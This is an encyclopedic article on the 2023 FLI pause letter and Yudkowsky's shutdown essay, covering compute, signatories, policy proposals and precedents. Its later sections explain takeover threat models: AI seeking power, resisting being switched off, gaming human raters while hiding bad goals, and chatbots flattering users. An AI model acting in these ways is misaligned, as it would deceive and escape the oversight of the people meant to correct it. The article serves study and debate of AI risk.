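# Calls in 2023 to pause or shut down frontier AI training

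## The two demands of March 2023 and their setting

In late March 2023, a nonprofit and an AI theorist separately demanded that the world stop training its most powerful AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that soon carried thousands of signatures, called on every AI laboratory to halt for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an essay for TIME magazine, argued that this was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, with governments willing to bomb a data center if a country that had not agreed to the halt built one anyway.

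Both demands drew attention around the world, and neither succeeded. By September, The Guardian (2023) reported that the letter had failed to win any pause in the development of the most ambitious systems. A pause, which lasts for a limited time or until stated conditions are met, is a much smaller request than a shutdown, which is an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs with no exceptions for states or militaries. People sometimes confuse the two demands because they appeared within about a day of each other and Yudkowsky wrote his in reply to the letter.

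### Training and compute

Training is the stage at which an AI model acquires its abilities. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions or more of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the network's output is gibberish at first. The developer's software gives the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next word fragment). The software then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the real next word more likely, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Most of that text comes from the internet, as Kahn (2023) explained in the Fortune article *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign open letter*.

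A network can predict how a contract or a computer program continues more easily if it has picked up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, so a long enough training run tends to produce these. Developers don't write them in, so they can't simply look up what a model has learned. The letter and Yudkowsky both relied heavily on this fact.

The finished network only continues text, so developers spend further months turning it into a usable assistant, for instance by adjusting it toward answers that human raters prefer. An OpenAI spokesperson told *Wired*, for its article *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023), that the company had worked for more than six months on GPT-4's safety and alignment after training it. (Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend.) The institute wanted more of this later work, but it wanted to pause the next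 big training run.

A training run is the single long computation in which a model learns from data. Its size is usually given as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Large-Scale AI Models*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, puts GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at roughly 10²³ FLOP. Another public table, *Compute-intensive models*, puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵, on the order of a hundred times more. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate, because OpenAI did not publish one with the model. If one data-center chip of that generation managed about 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, a single chip would have needed more than 6,000 years to train GPT-4, and 25,000 chips working together would have needed a little over three months.

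Companies used so much arithmetic in training because, up to 2023, using more had kept producing better models. A network with more parameters can hold finer patterns, more text gives it more patterns to learn, and the cost of a run grows with both. Researchers had plotted prediction error against training compute and found that the error fell along a smooth curve over many orders of magnitude, so a company could forecast fairly well how much better at prediction its next model would be. It was much harder to forecast which practical skills the model would gain as a result. The institute had this difficulty in mind when it complained of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

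Computing power is not the only driver of AI progress, though. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law blog's summary of an international expert review, also lists better algorithms and better data. On the day the letter was published, Kahn pointed out that it did not define "powerful". Two days later, the Future of Life Institute answered in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers regard the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful a system is, and suggested that a pause could apply above some threshold.

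Very few companies could train frontier models, meaning those at least as capable as any yet built. A training run of GPT-4's size needs a GPU cluster, which is thousands of AI chips in a data center linked tightly enough to work on one model, and engineers who can keep it running for months. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the most advanced models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, about half of it for the chips. Spending has been growing 2.4-fold a year, so costs were lower in early 2023, but universities and most firms already could not afford them. The institute described its request as addressed to "a very small pool of actors".

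GPT-4 was the first model in Epoch AI's records to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than 30 others have since reached that scale. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. One of them was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which the *Compute-intensive models* table lists at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times as much as GPT-4. A pause set at GPT-4's level would have had to cover only a handful of laboratories in March 2023 but would have to cover many more today.

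### The race after ChatGPT

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in June 2020, but few people outside the field noticed either. ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an improved GPT-3 and opened to the public in November 2022, drew much wider attention. Rival companies hurried to release similar products, as Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

The sharpest contest was between Microsoft and Google. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI and built its technology into the search engine Bing. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance". Yudkowsky later cited the remark as evidence of how lightly the industry took the danger. Google had invented some of the methods behind GPT-4 and had strong language models, but until that year it had kept them from the public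 over ethical concerns. *Wired* reported that Google now seemed to be rushing, as it launched a chatbot called Bard and gave outside developers access to its language model PaLM.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. The model did well on many academic tests and solved problems that earlier systems could not, but it still made trivial errors and invented facts. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who signed the letter, complained to *Wired* that researchers and the public had barely had time to explore the uses and misuses of ChatGPT before OpenAI upgraded it. He signed because of the pace alone, and added that he was not personally worried about existential dangers.

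### The people behind the demands

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, including AI and nuclear weapons. Its founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who is its president, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, according to VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. The institute often publishes open letters, and an earlier one on autonomous weapons has collected more signatures than the pause letter. Its staff wrote the 2023 text in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Others first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign it.

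The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a much smaller nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on aligning superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Yudkowsky then led its research. TIME introduced him as a decision theorist who had worked on alignment since 2001 and whom many regard as a founder of the field. He refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it understated the danger, but he said a six-month moratorium was better than none. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, signed it.

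### From 22 to 30 March

The institute dated its letter 22 March, eight days after the release of GPT-4, and held it under a press embargo. Someone shared it on social media too early, which is probably why accounts of its publication differ by a day. VICE reported that it appeared on Tuesday, 28 March, while Yudkowsky, writing on the 29th, referred to a letter "published today". A leak on the evening of the 28th and an official release some hours later would fit both accounts. Kahn's article in Fortune, published at 6:34 a.m. US Eastern time on Wednesday, 29 March, already reported more than 1,100 signatories.

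A draft of the letter, released early, described GPT-5 as in training, and *Wired* quoted that version. OpenAI told the magazine that it was not training GPT-5, and the institute dropped the phrase from the final text.

Bengio and Tegmark defended the letter at a press conference on Wednesday, 29 March, and TIME published Yudkowsky's essay at 6:01 p.m. Eastern that evening. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), shows that the next day's briefing began at 2:32 p.m. and dealt mostly with an American reporter's arrest in Russia and a school shooting in Nashville. Late in the briefing, a journalist asked whether the administration would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wished. He then quoted the essay's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die", and the room laughed. Jean-Pierre replied that a "comprehensive process" was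 in place. Asher's report for The Independent, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (2023), identifies the journalist as Peter Doocy of Fox News.

On 30 and 31 March, Yudkowsky added notes clarifying what he had and had not meant about the use of force. The institute published its answers to common questions on 31 March.

### Signatures, real and forged

Anyone could add a name to the letter online, and at first the checks were weak. Before the embargo lifted, Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were listed near the top. *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that when Gorrell asked the institute about them, Anthony Aguirre, one of its officers, replied that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's was added. VICE found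 that impostors had also signed as China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. In response, the institute froze the public list but kept collecting names, and it confirmed the most prominent signatories directly.

The forgeries hurt the letter's reputation in its first days but do not much change the list of its supporters. Bengio, Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and several researchers at Google's laboratory DeepMind all signed. According to VICE, nobody from OpenAI did. It is less clear how far the signatories agreed with the letter. Emad Mostaque, the head of the AI company Stability AI, signed and then wrote that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University asked the institute to remove his name a day after signing.

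The number of signatures reported varies with the date. The Future of Life Institute's 5 May 2023 copy of the letter gives 27,565, The Guardian reported more than 30,000 that September, and the institute's running list, *FLI Open Letters*, now shows 31,810. VICE's article does not fit this sequence, because it is written as if in the week the letter was published but already gives "more than 30,000". That figure may include names that the institute had not yet vetted, or VICE may have updated it later.

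### The demands side by side

The table compares the Future of Life Institute's letter with the full text of the TIME essay. Neither has a formal test for when training may resume, so the entries in the row on resuming are based on each text's purpose for stopping.

| | Pause letter | TIME essay |
|---|---|---|
| **Length** | At least six months | Indefinite. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years or more |
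| **Scope** | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Other research and existing products continue | All large training runs and all large GPU clusters, with a cap on training compute that moves down over the years |
| **Who must comply** | All AI laboratories, including "all key actors", whom the letter does not name | Everyone in the world, including countries that refuse to sign |
| **Exceptions** | None stated for training above GPT-4's level | None for governments or militaries. Possibly one for AI trained only on biology problems and not on internet text, to be dropped if it complicates matters |
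| **Enforcement** | A public and verifiable pause by the laboratories; a government moratorium if they do not act quickly. No method of verification | International agreements, tracking of every GPU sold, and airstrikes on rogue data centers, even at some risk of nuclear war |
| **Condition for resuming** | Shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" | No date or test. By implication, knowing how to build superhuman AI that does not kill everyone |
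| **Main danger feared** | Propaganda, mass loss of jobs, and humans losing control of civilization | The death of every human, and of all other biological life, soon after someone builds a superhuman AI |

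## The case for a six-month pause

In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute argued that AI systems as capable as people could do great harm, so developers should plan for them with great care. It took this principle from the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines that came out of a conference it held in 2017 and that thousands of researchers have signed. The institute said nobody was planning with that care because the laboratories were racing to build systems that even their makers could not "understand, predict, or reliably control". It also said these systems were starting to match people at general tasks, citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by researchers at Microsoft. Its evidence of GPT-4's ability therefore came from the two companies that were selling the model.

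The institute then asked whether humanity should let machines flood its information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace it, or risk losing control of its civilization. It objected to "unelected tech leaders" making such decisions for everyone, but did not argue that any of these things would happen. A reader could therefore share the objection while thinking the risks small.

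### Four dangers

Each question implies a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a technology would cause harm, but the institute left out the steps. It listed twelve books and papers in a footnote to its opening claim about risk but did not tie any of them to a particular question, so a reader who wants the steps has to match the works to the questions by subject.

The worry about propaganda is mostly that language models make it cheaper. Governments and fraudsters used to have to pay writers to produce persuasive lies, which limited how many they could put out, and a language model removes most of that expense. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a language model strings likely words together regardless of whether they are true, and that readers take fluent text to mean something anyway. They added that extremists could use such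 text to fill a message board with apparent supporters. Bender and Gebru soon objected to the institute's use of their paper. Weidinger and colleagues (2021), at DeepMind, listed cheaper disinformation among 21 possible harms from language models. This danger does not require a machine with its own aims or a model more capable than GPT-4.

Mass unemployment would follow if models could do most work more cheaply than people and employers replaced staff faster than new kinds of work appeared. The relevant paper on the list is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Eloundou and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI. It estimated that about 80 percent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19 percent could have at least half affected. A task counted as affected if a model, or software built on one, could cut the time it takes by at least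 half without loss of quality. This measures time saved, which does not translate directly into lost jobs. An accountant who finishes the books in half the time might be laid off, or might take on twice as many clients. The paper supports a prediction of large changes in work, but not of every job being automated.

Nonhuman minds could replace people without any malfunction or revolt. Software costs almost nothing to copy, while a person takes about two decades to raise and train. Once a program can do any job a person can, its owner can run a million copies, and the firms and armies that keep people in charge start losing to those that don't. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme result of this competition, in which digital workers multiply until wages fall below what a human needs to live, and the economy keeps growing with perhaps nobody left to enjoy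 it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) described a milder version called enfeeblement, in which people hand over so many important tasks that they lose the know-how to take them back. Alignment research alone would not prevent these outcomes, because they could happen even if the machines did what their owners wanted.

Loss of control, the subject of most of the works on the list, does involve a machine that its makers did not want. Developers train a system by rewarding it for results, and it may come to pursue something that merely went along with reward during training. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and no interference, so a capable enough system would have reason to acquire the first two and to stop people from switching it off. Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument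 into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones held:

- It becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan and act with great skill (65 percent).
- People have strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40 percent).
- Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65 percent).
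- The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power (40 percent).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5 percent, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The numbers are personal judgments, but the list of claims is useful because a skeptic can identify which one they reject.

None of the four questions is about weapons, but the Future of Life Institute raised the subject within days. In its FAQ, it cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to design poisons. The model generated some 40,000 molecules in about six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The institute's March newsletter mistakenly called these chemicals pathogens. The model was small and specialized, so a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would not have affected it.

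The same mismatch weakens the argument from propaganda and jobs. Both harms could come from models already on sale, which the institute proposed to leave alone. A pause would at most have kept these harms from getting worse. Replacement and loss of control require systems that nobody had built in 2023, so stopping the next training run would address the cause of these dangers. The case for a pause therefore rests mainly on the two dangers with the least direct evidence.

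### The burden of proof

The institute wanted developers to show that a powerful system would be safe before they built it, with stronger proof for systems that could have larger effects. Companies can normally release software without proving it is safe. The institute later cited drug approval, which requires such proof before a medicine can be sold, as a model.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for laboratories to write safety protocols during the pause that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. It claimed "ample legal precedent" for this and cited the OECD AI Principles, which dozens of governments have endorsed. But the passage it quoted only requires that AI systems not pose "unreasonable safety risk", a much lower standard. Cars meet that standard, although nobody could prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a given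 car will never kill its driver.

Taken literally, the criminal standard could have kept a pause in force for years. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper for legislators dated 12 April, cites a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI experts in which nearly half gave at least a 10 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", on the level of human extinction. With opinion that divided, it is hard to see how anyone could have called the remaining doubt unreasonable. Yet the same paper proposed an easier test for releasing a system, which left it unclear what a laboratory would have to prove. Under that test, auditors would certify a system if the developer had taken appropriate measures against the risks and disclosed any "residual risks deemed tolerable".

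The institute quoted OpenAI to support its case for a pause. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement from February 2023, the company had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and that the most advanced developers might need to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". The institute replied, "We agree. That point is now."

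OpenAI had conceded that training might call for outside review and that competitors might have to agree to limit the growth of training compute, but it had not conceded a pause. Under such a limit, each company could still train a larger model every year. The institute wanted no training of models above GPT-4's level for at least six months. OpenAI had also not said when "some point" would come, which in practice left the timing to OpenAI.

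### What the six months were for

The laboratories were to spend the pause writing the safety protocols with independent experts, and to shift their research toward making existing systems accurate, understandable and aligned. On 31 March the institute described a more modest "central hope", that companies that would otherwise be racing would coordinate on how to proceed safely. It suspected that the companies would welcome a pause but that none felt able to stop alone.

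Hardly anyone behind the letter thought six months would be enough. The institute admitted that its governance proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Yoshua Bengio told the press conference that society would not find all the solutions in that time, "but we have to start somewhere", according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an article from Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. In the April paper the institute argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still". Legislators take years to write a law, and the technology they had in mind at the start may be obsolete by the time they finish. A pause would let them catch up a little, but the technology would start advancing again as soon as the pause ended.

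The institute also used the short duration to answer the worry that other countries would catch up. Six months was too short for that, it said, and nobody "wins" by building a system that they can't control. But the institute had asked for *at least* six months, and in April it described a pause that would last until the protocols were in place. Waiting for proof of safety beyond a reasonable doubt might well give a rival time to catch up. That would leave only the argument about control, which persuades only people who already believe that the next systems could be uncontrollable.

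In the letter, the institute called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not quickly agree to a pause. It wrote nothing else about compulsion and named no government, law or penalty. The seven recommendations in the April paper do not include a moratorium.

### The policy list

The institute meant its recommendations to apply whether or not the laboratories paused.

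| Recommendation | Main content |
|---|---|
| **Outside audits** | Accredited auditors certify a system before release if it is general-purpose, took a large amount of compute to train, or is likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing |
| **Control of computing power** | Developers complete a risk assessment before they get access to large amounts of AI computing power. Chip suppliers and cloud companies check who their customers are, and software in the chips alerts regulators to unauthorized large training runs |
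| **National AI agencies** | Each agency decides which systems it oversees, demands impact assessments and acts on the risks it finds. It also keeps records of AI accidents |
| **Liability** | Developers of general-purpose systems pay for the harm their systems cause, even if they were not careless |
| **Leaks** | Developers put a hidden identifying mark in each model so that they can take legal action over stolen copies |
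| **Safety research** | Governments spend more on it, including at least 25 percent of the resources of any new national AI laboratories |
| **AI-made content** | Governments fund ways to trace where content came from. Companies disclose when a person is talking to a chatbot and put the user's interests first |

Only the rule on computing power would let a regulator stop a training run before it began. The institute chose computing power because a government can measure it more easily than talent, data or algorithms, and because few companies make the necessary chips. It also pointed to gaps in American policy. Since 2022 exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to certain countries, but this did not help the government detect a large cluster inside the United States, and some Chinese companies avoided the license requirement by renting chips from cloud providers.

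Recent events, such as the leak of Meta's language model LLaMA onto the internet in early March, prompted some of the other items. In April, Meta still did not know who had leaked the model. On research, the institute contrasted nearly $100 billion of private AI investment in 2022 with an estimated 100 or so people working full-time on AI safety, though it thought this estimate was probably too low.

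In its March letter, the institute asked whether to automate away all the jobs and called for well-funded institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI would cause. Its April paper, published three weeks later, omits the call for such institutions, and none of its seven recommendations deals with jobs or wages.

### The Asilomar precedent

When asked for a precedent, the institute pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. Biologists had learned to make it in the early 1970s, and some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and spread.

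In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other spliced DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into DNA that can copy itself in a cell. The letter asked only for careful thought about a third kind, which put animal DNA into bacteria. By most accounts, researchers complied.

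About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in late February 1975. They replaced the halt with rules that matched the precautions to the danger of each experiment, and they ruled out a few experiments entirely. The halt had lasted about seven months. (The institute wrote that scientists stopped such work in the 1960s and 1970s, but nobody could make recombinant DNA in the 1960s.) In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, issued similar guidelines, which its grant recipients had to follow.

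In 1974, biologists who were unsure how dangerous their work was stopped for about half a year, wrote rules and started again, much as the pause letter proposed for AI. But the biologists who asked for the halt were asking to stop their own work. Berg had already postponed a risky experiment, and his co-signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic technique. The pause letter had some signatories from DeepMind, but nobody from OpenAI and no head of a leading laboratory. The biologists also relied largely on public grants, which gave the government an easy way to enforce the rules, whereas the AI companies had private money and products on sale.

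The most important difference may be that the biologists knew roughly what precautions to take. They could work in sealed laboratories and use weakened bacteria that would die outside them, so a conference of a few days could settle most of the rules. Nobody in 2023 had equivalent precautions for large language models. The institute hoped experts would invent them during the pause, which is a much harder task than the one at Asilomar.

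Asilomar also did not demonstrably prevent a disaster. The feared epidemics never happened, and regulators relaxed the rules within a few years as evidence of safety built up. The precedent supports the claim that a short halt need not seriously harm a field, but it is much weaker evidence that competing companies would agree to one.

In a footnote to the letter, the institute gave human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics and gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous) as other examples of restraint. These show that societies can hold back from a technology for a long time, though none of them was the focus of competition between some of the world's richest companies.

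### Why people signed

In *Why They're Worried*, a paper written for a data science course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories, while others answered written questions. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, law professors and chief executives.

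Struckman and Kupiec called their sample exceptionally small and biased. It leans toward MIT and leaves out everyone who shared the worry but refused to sign. People who wanted to explain or qualify their signature may also have been more likely to reply. The study therefore can't establish what share of the tens of thousands of signatories held a given view, but it does show that a signature might mean little.

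Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed the letter. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that any signatory expected one. He did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing, although the letter he signed called for a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Most participants did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears.

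They mainly wanted to attract attention and slow the industry down. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought that the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was aiming at governments, and told the students that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Joe Kwon, a researcher who works on making models more reliable, would have been content if the letter had drawn public attention to the risks, even if the moratorium had failed. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders agreed that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

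A few participants did want frontier development to stop. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought nobody could safely build systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity was too high. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, urged caution because engineers usually release something, see what goes wrong and fix it, but with advanced AI there might be only "one shot at getting something right".

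Most interviewees brought up lost jobs, several feared misinformation, and many worried that a few companies would become too powerful. The institute had only hinted at this last danger in the letter, with its remark about tech leaders, but named it directly in its answers to common questions and again in the April paper. Most of these concerns stemmed from the fact that developers did not understand their own models. Struckman and Kupiec recalled that when Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author of the *Sparks* paper, whether GPT-4 had developed goals of its own, Bubeck answered, "We have no idea."

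All the signatories in the study wanted some regulation, but they disagreed about how much. Perilli wanted inspectors to be able to examine a model's training data. Vardi and Phillip Isola, an MIT computer scientist, mentioned controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), wanted strong rules for industry but wanted research to remain free.

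If the signatories in the study were roughly typical, many people signed the letter to draw attention to the issue and shared critics' doubts that a pause was realistic. But the study weakens the institute's case, because it makes the long list of eminent names poor evidence that experts thought a six-month pause was the right policy.

### From a pause to a prohibition

By 30 May 2023 the Future of Life Institute saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", as it wrote in *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023). It then turned to legislation, and when the six months ended in September, it published signatories' calls for regulation in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). In October it joined the youth group Encode Justice in an open letter that asked for three specific American policies and mentioned AI licensing in its title.

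On 22 October 2025, two years after its call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence open letter (Nolan 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*). It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public gives its "strong" support.

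This position is stricter because it replaces the six-month pause with a prohibition of no fixed length. It also adds public consent as a formal condition, so the public could refuse superintelligence even if every scientist agreed it was safe. That condition is new, though it follows from the 2023 complaint about unelected tech leaders.

But the 2025 statement also restricts less in the short term. The 2023 letter would have stopped all training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, whereas a company could comply with the statement and still train larger models, as long as it was not developing superintelligence. In the institute's announcement, now dated 2026, Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for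 a Prohibition*).

It is unclear where the prohibition would begin, because the institute defined superintelligence in two ways. The statement's website defines it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The announcement uses "most cognitive tasks" instead, and a ban based on that wording would take effect earlier. Developers could not tell from either definition which training run will cross the line.

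The institute's coalition had also changed. Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Harari supported both texts. New supporters in 2025 included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the 2025 coalition the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

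The institute released a poll of Americans on the same day to show that the public agreed. In it, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the current state of unregulated development. Only the first figure bears directly on the statement. Tegmark summed up the poll as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which goes too far because the other 95 percent must include people who were undecided or wanted only light rules.

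The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the statement's first day, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter put the number above 50,000. The institute's more recent totals conflict. In mid-2026, the statement's website showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of open letters showed 134,015. The larger number may include petitions that the website leaves out. Both totals are more than twice the pause letter's 31,810.

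## The case for an indefinite worldwide shutdown

In 2023, Yudkowsky was already calling for a halt with no end date, and a much wider one than the Future of Life Institute wanted even in 2025. In his TIME essay, he called a six-month moratorium better than nothing, but he declined to sign the institute's pause letter because it discussed "human-competitive" AI, while he was worried about AI smarter than people. He wrote that he would have backed a six-month halt if that were all a plan for survival required, but that nobody had such a plan.

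Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, signed the pause letter, though Yudkowsky did not. The two later wrote a book arguing for a shutdown, so they probably agreed about the danger and disagreed about whether to sign a letter calling for a weak measure.

### The argument in outline

Yudkowsky did not number his premises. Put in order, they run roughly like this:

1. Companies can reach superhuman AI with methods like the present ones.
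2. Nobody knows how to make such a system care about people.
3. A powerful system that does not care about people will use the world for its own ends, and people will die as a result.
4. Humanity would lose a conflict with it.
5. The first failure would kill everyone, so there would be no second attempt.
6. Learning to build such a system safely could take decades, and nobody has a plan for doing it sooner.
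7. Therefore no large training run is acceptable now, anywhere.

Yudkowsky had little room in a magazine essay to argue for most of these claims. In June 2022 he had published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone if developers built it by anything like the current route. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, replied that same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Christiano is a useful critic because he accepts so much of the case, including that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity. Reviewers raised other objections to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument.

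### Superhuman AI by present methods

In the essay, Yudkowsky assumed that AI would surpass human ability, and warned that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. He had argued earlier that human ability is not a natural ceiling. He pointed out in *AGI Ruin* that DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, surpassed all human knowledge of the game in about a day. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position, adds that Go programs took only a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

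Go is an unusually easy case, though. A program can play millions of games, each with a clear winner, while running a business or a laboratory has no such clear score. In *Book Review* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander considered a broader objection, that the danger could be a century away because superhuman AI might take many years to arrive, more years to spread through the economy, and more again to overcome humanity's head start. He replied that it is hard to choose numbers for these delays that put the chance of the worst case within a decade below 5 to 10 percent. Christiano does not expect a strong barrier around human level either, and progress since 2023 has made this premise harder to dispute.

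### Making a machine care about people

The orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named, holds that a mind could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise or kind. It resembles David Hume's view that reason can help people get what they want but can't by itself determine what they want. Programmers have made chess engines stronger for decades without changing the engines' goal of winning. Some philosophers answer that a clever enough mind would discover moral truths and act on them. But a mind could understand what people consider wrong without being moved by it, as swindlers do.

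The thesis establishes only that an intelligent, uncaring machine is possible. Yudkowsky needed the stronger claim that present methods would produce one, and his main evidence for it is human evolution. Natural selection favored the passing on of genes, and it gave people hunger, lust and a desire for status because these drives helped them do that in the ancestral environment. Once people had contraception, they could satisfy the drives without having children. Yudkowsky regards this as the only known case of an optimization process producing a general intelligence, and that intelligence did not end up pursuing what the process had selected for. A developer who rewards a model for helpful behavior might likewise get a mix of other drives that happen to produce helpful behavior during training.

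He also had an explanation for why training might get a system's abilities right and its goals wrong. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but if a system with a bad goal behaves well on every test, there is nothing for training to correct. Human raters also make predictable mistakes, which a system may learn to exploit to win their approval. And developers can't check a system's goals by inspecting the billions of numbers inside it.

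Engineers might aim instead for a machine that does not share human values but lets people correct it or switch it off, a property alignment researchers call corrigibility. MIRI looked for a mathematical description of such an agent and did not find one. The difficulty is that even a harmless goal gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off, since a robot that is off can't fetch coffee. Christiano thinks MIRI's failure is weak evidence that the problem is hard, because he thinks MIRI would also fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve.

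Yudkowsky's standard for success was low. He would have accepted a system that carried out an enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought the problem was solvable in principle, and guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers deliberately choose what to reward. He argues that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely show both traits across the whole range of present human behavior, though the effect might break down far above human ability. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, Collier adds that current models learn from human writing and that their misbehavior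 has had very ordinary causes. For instance, chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps people using them.

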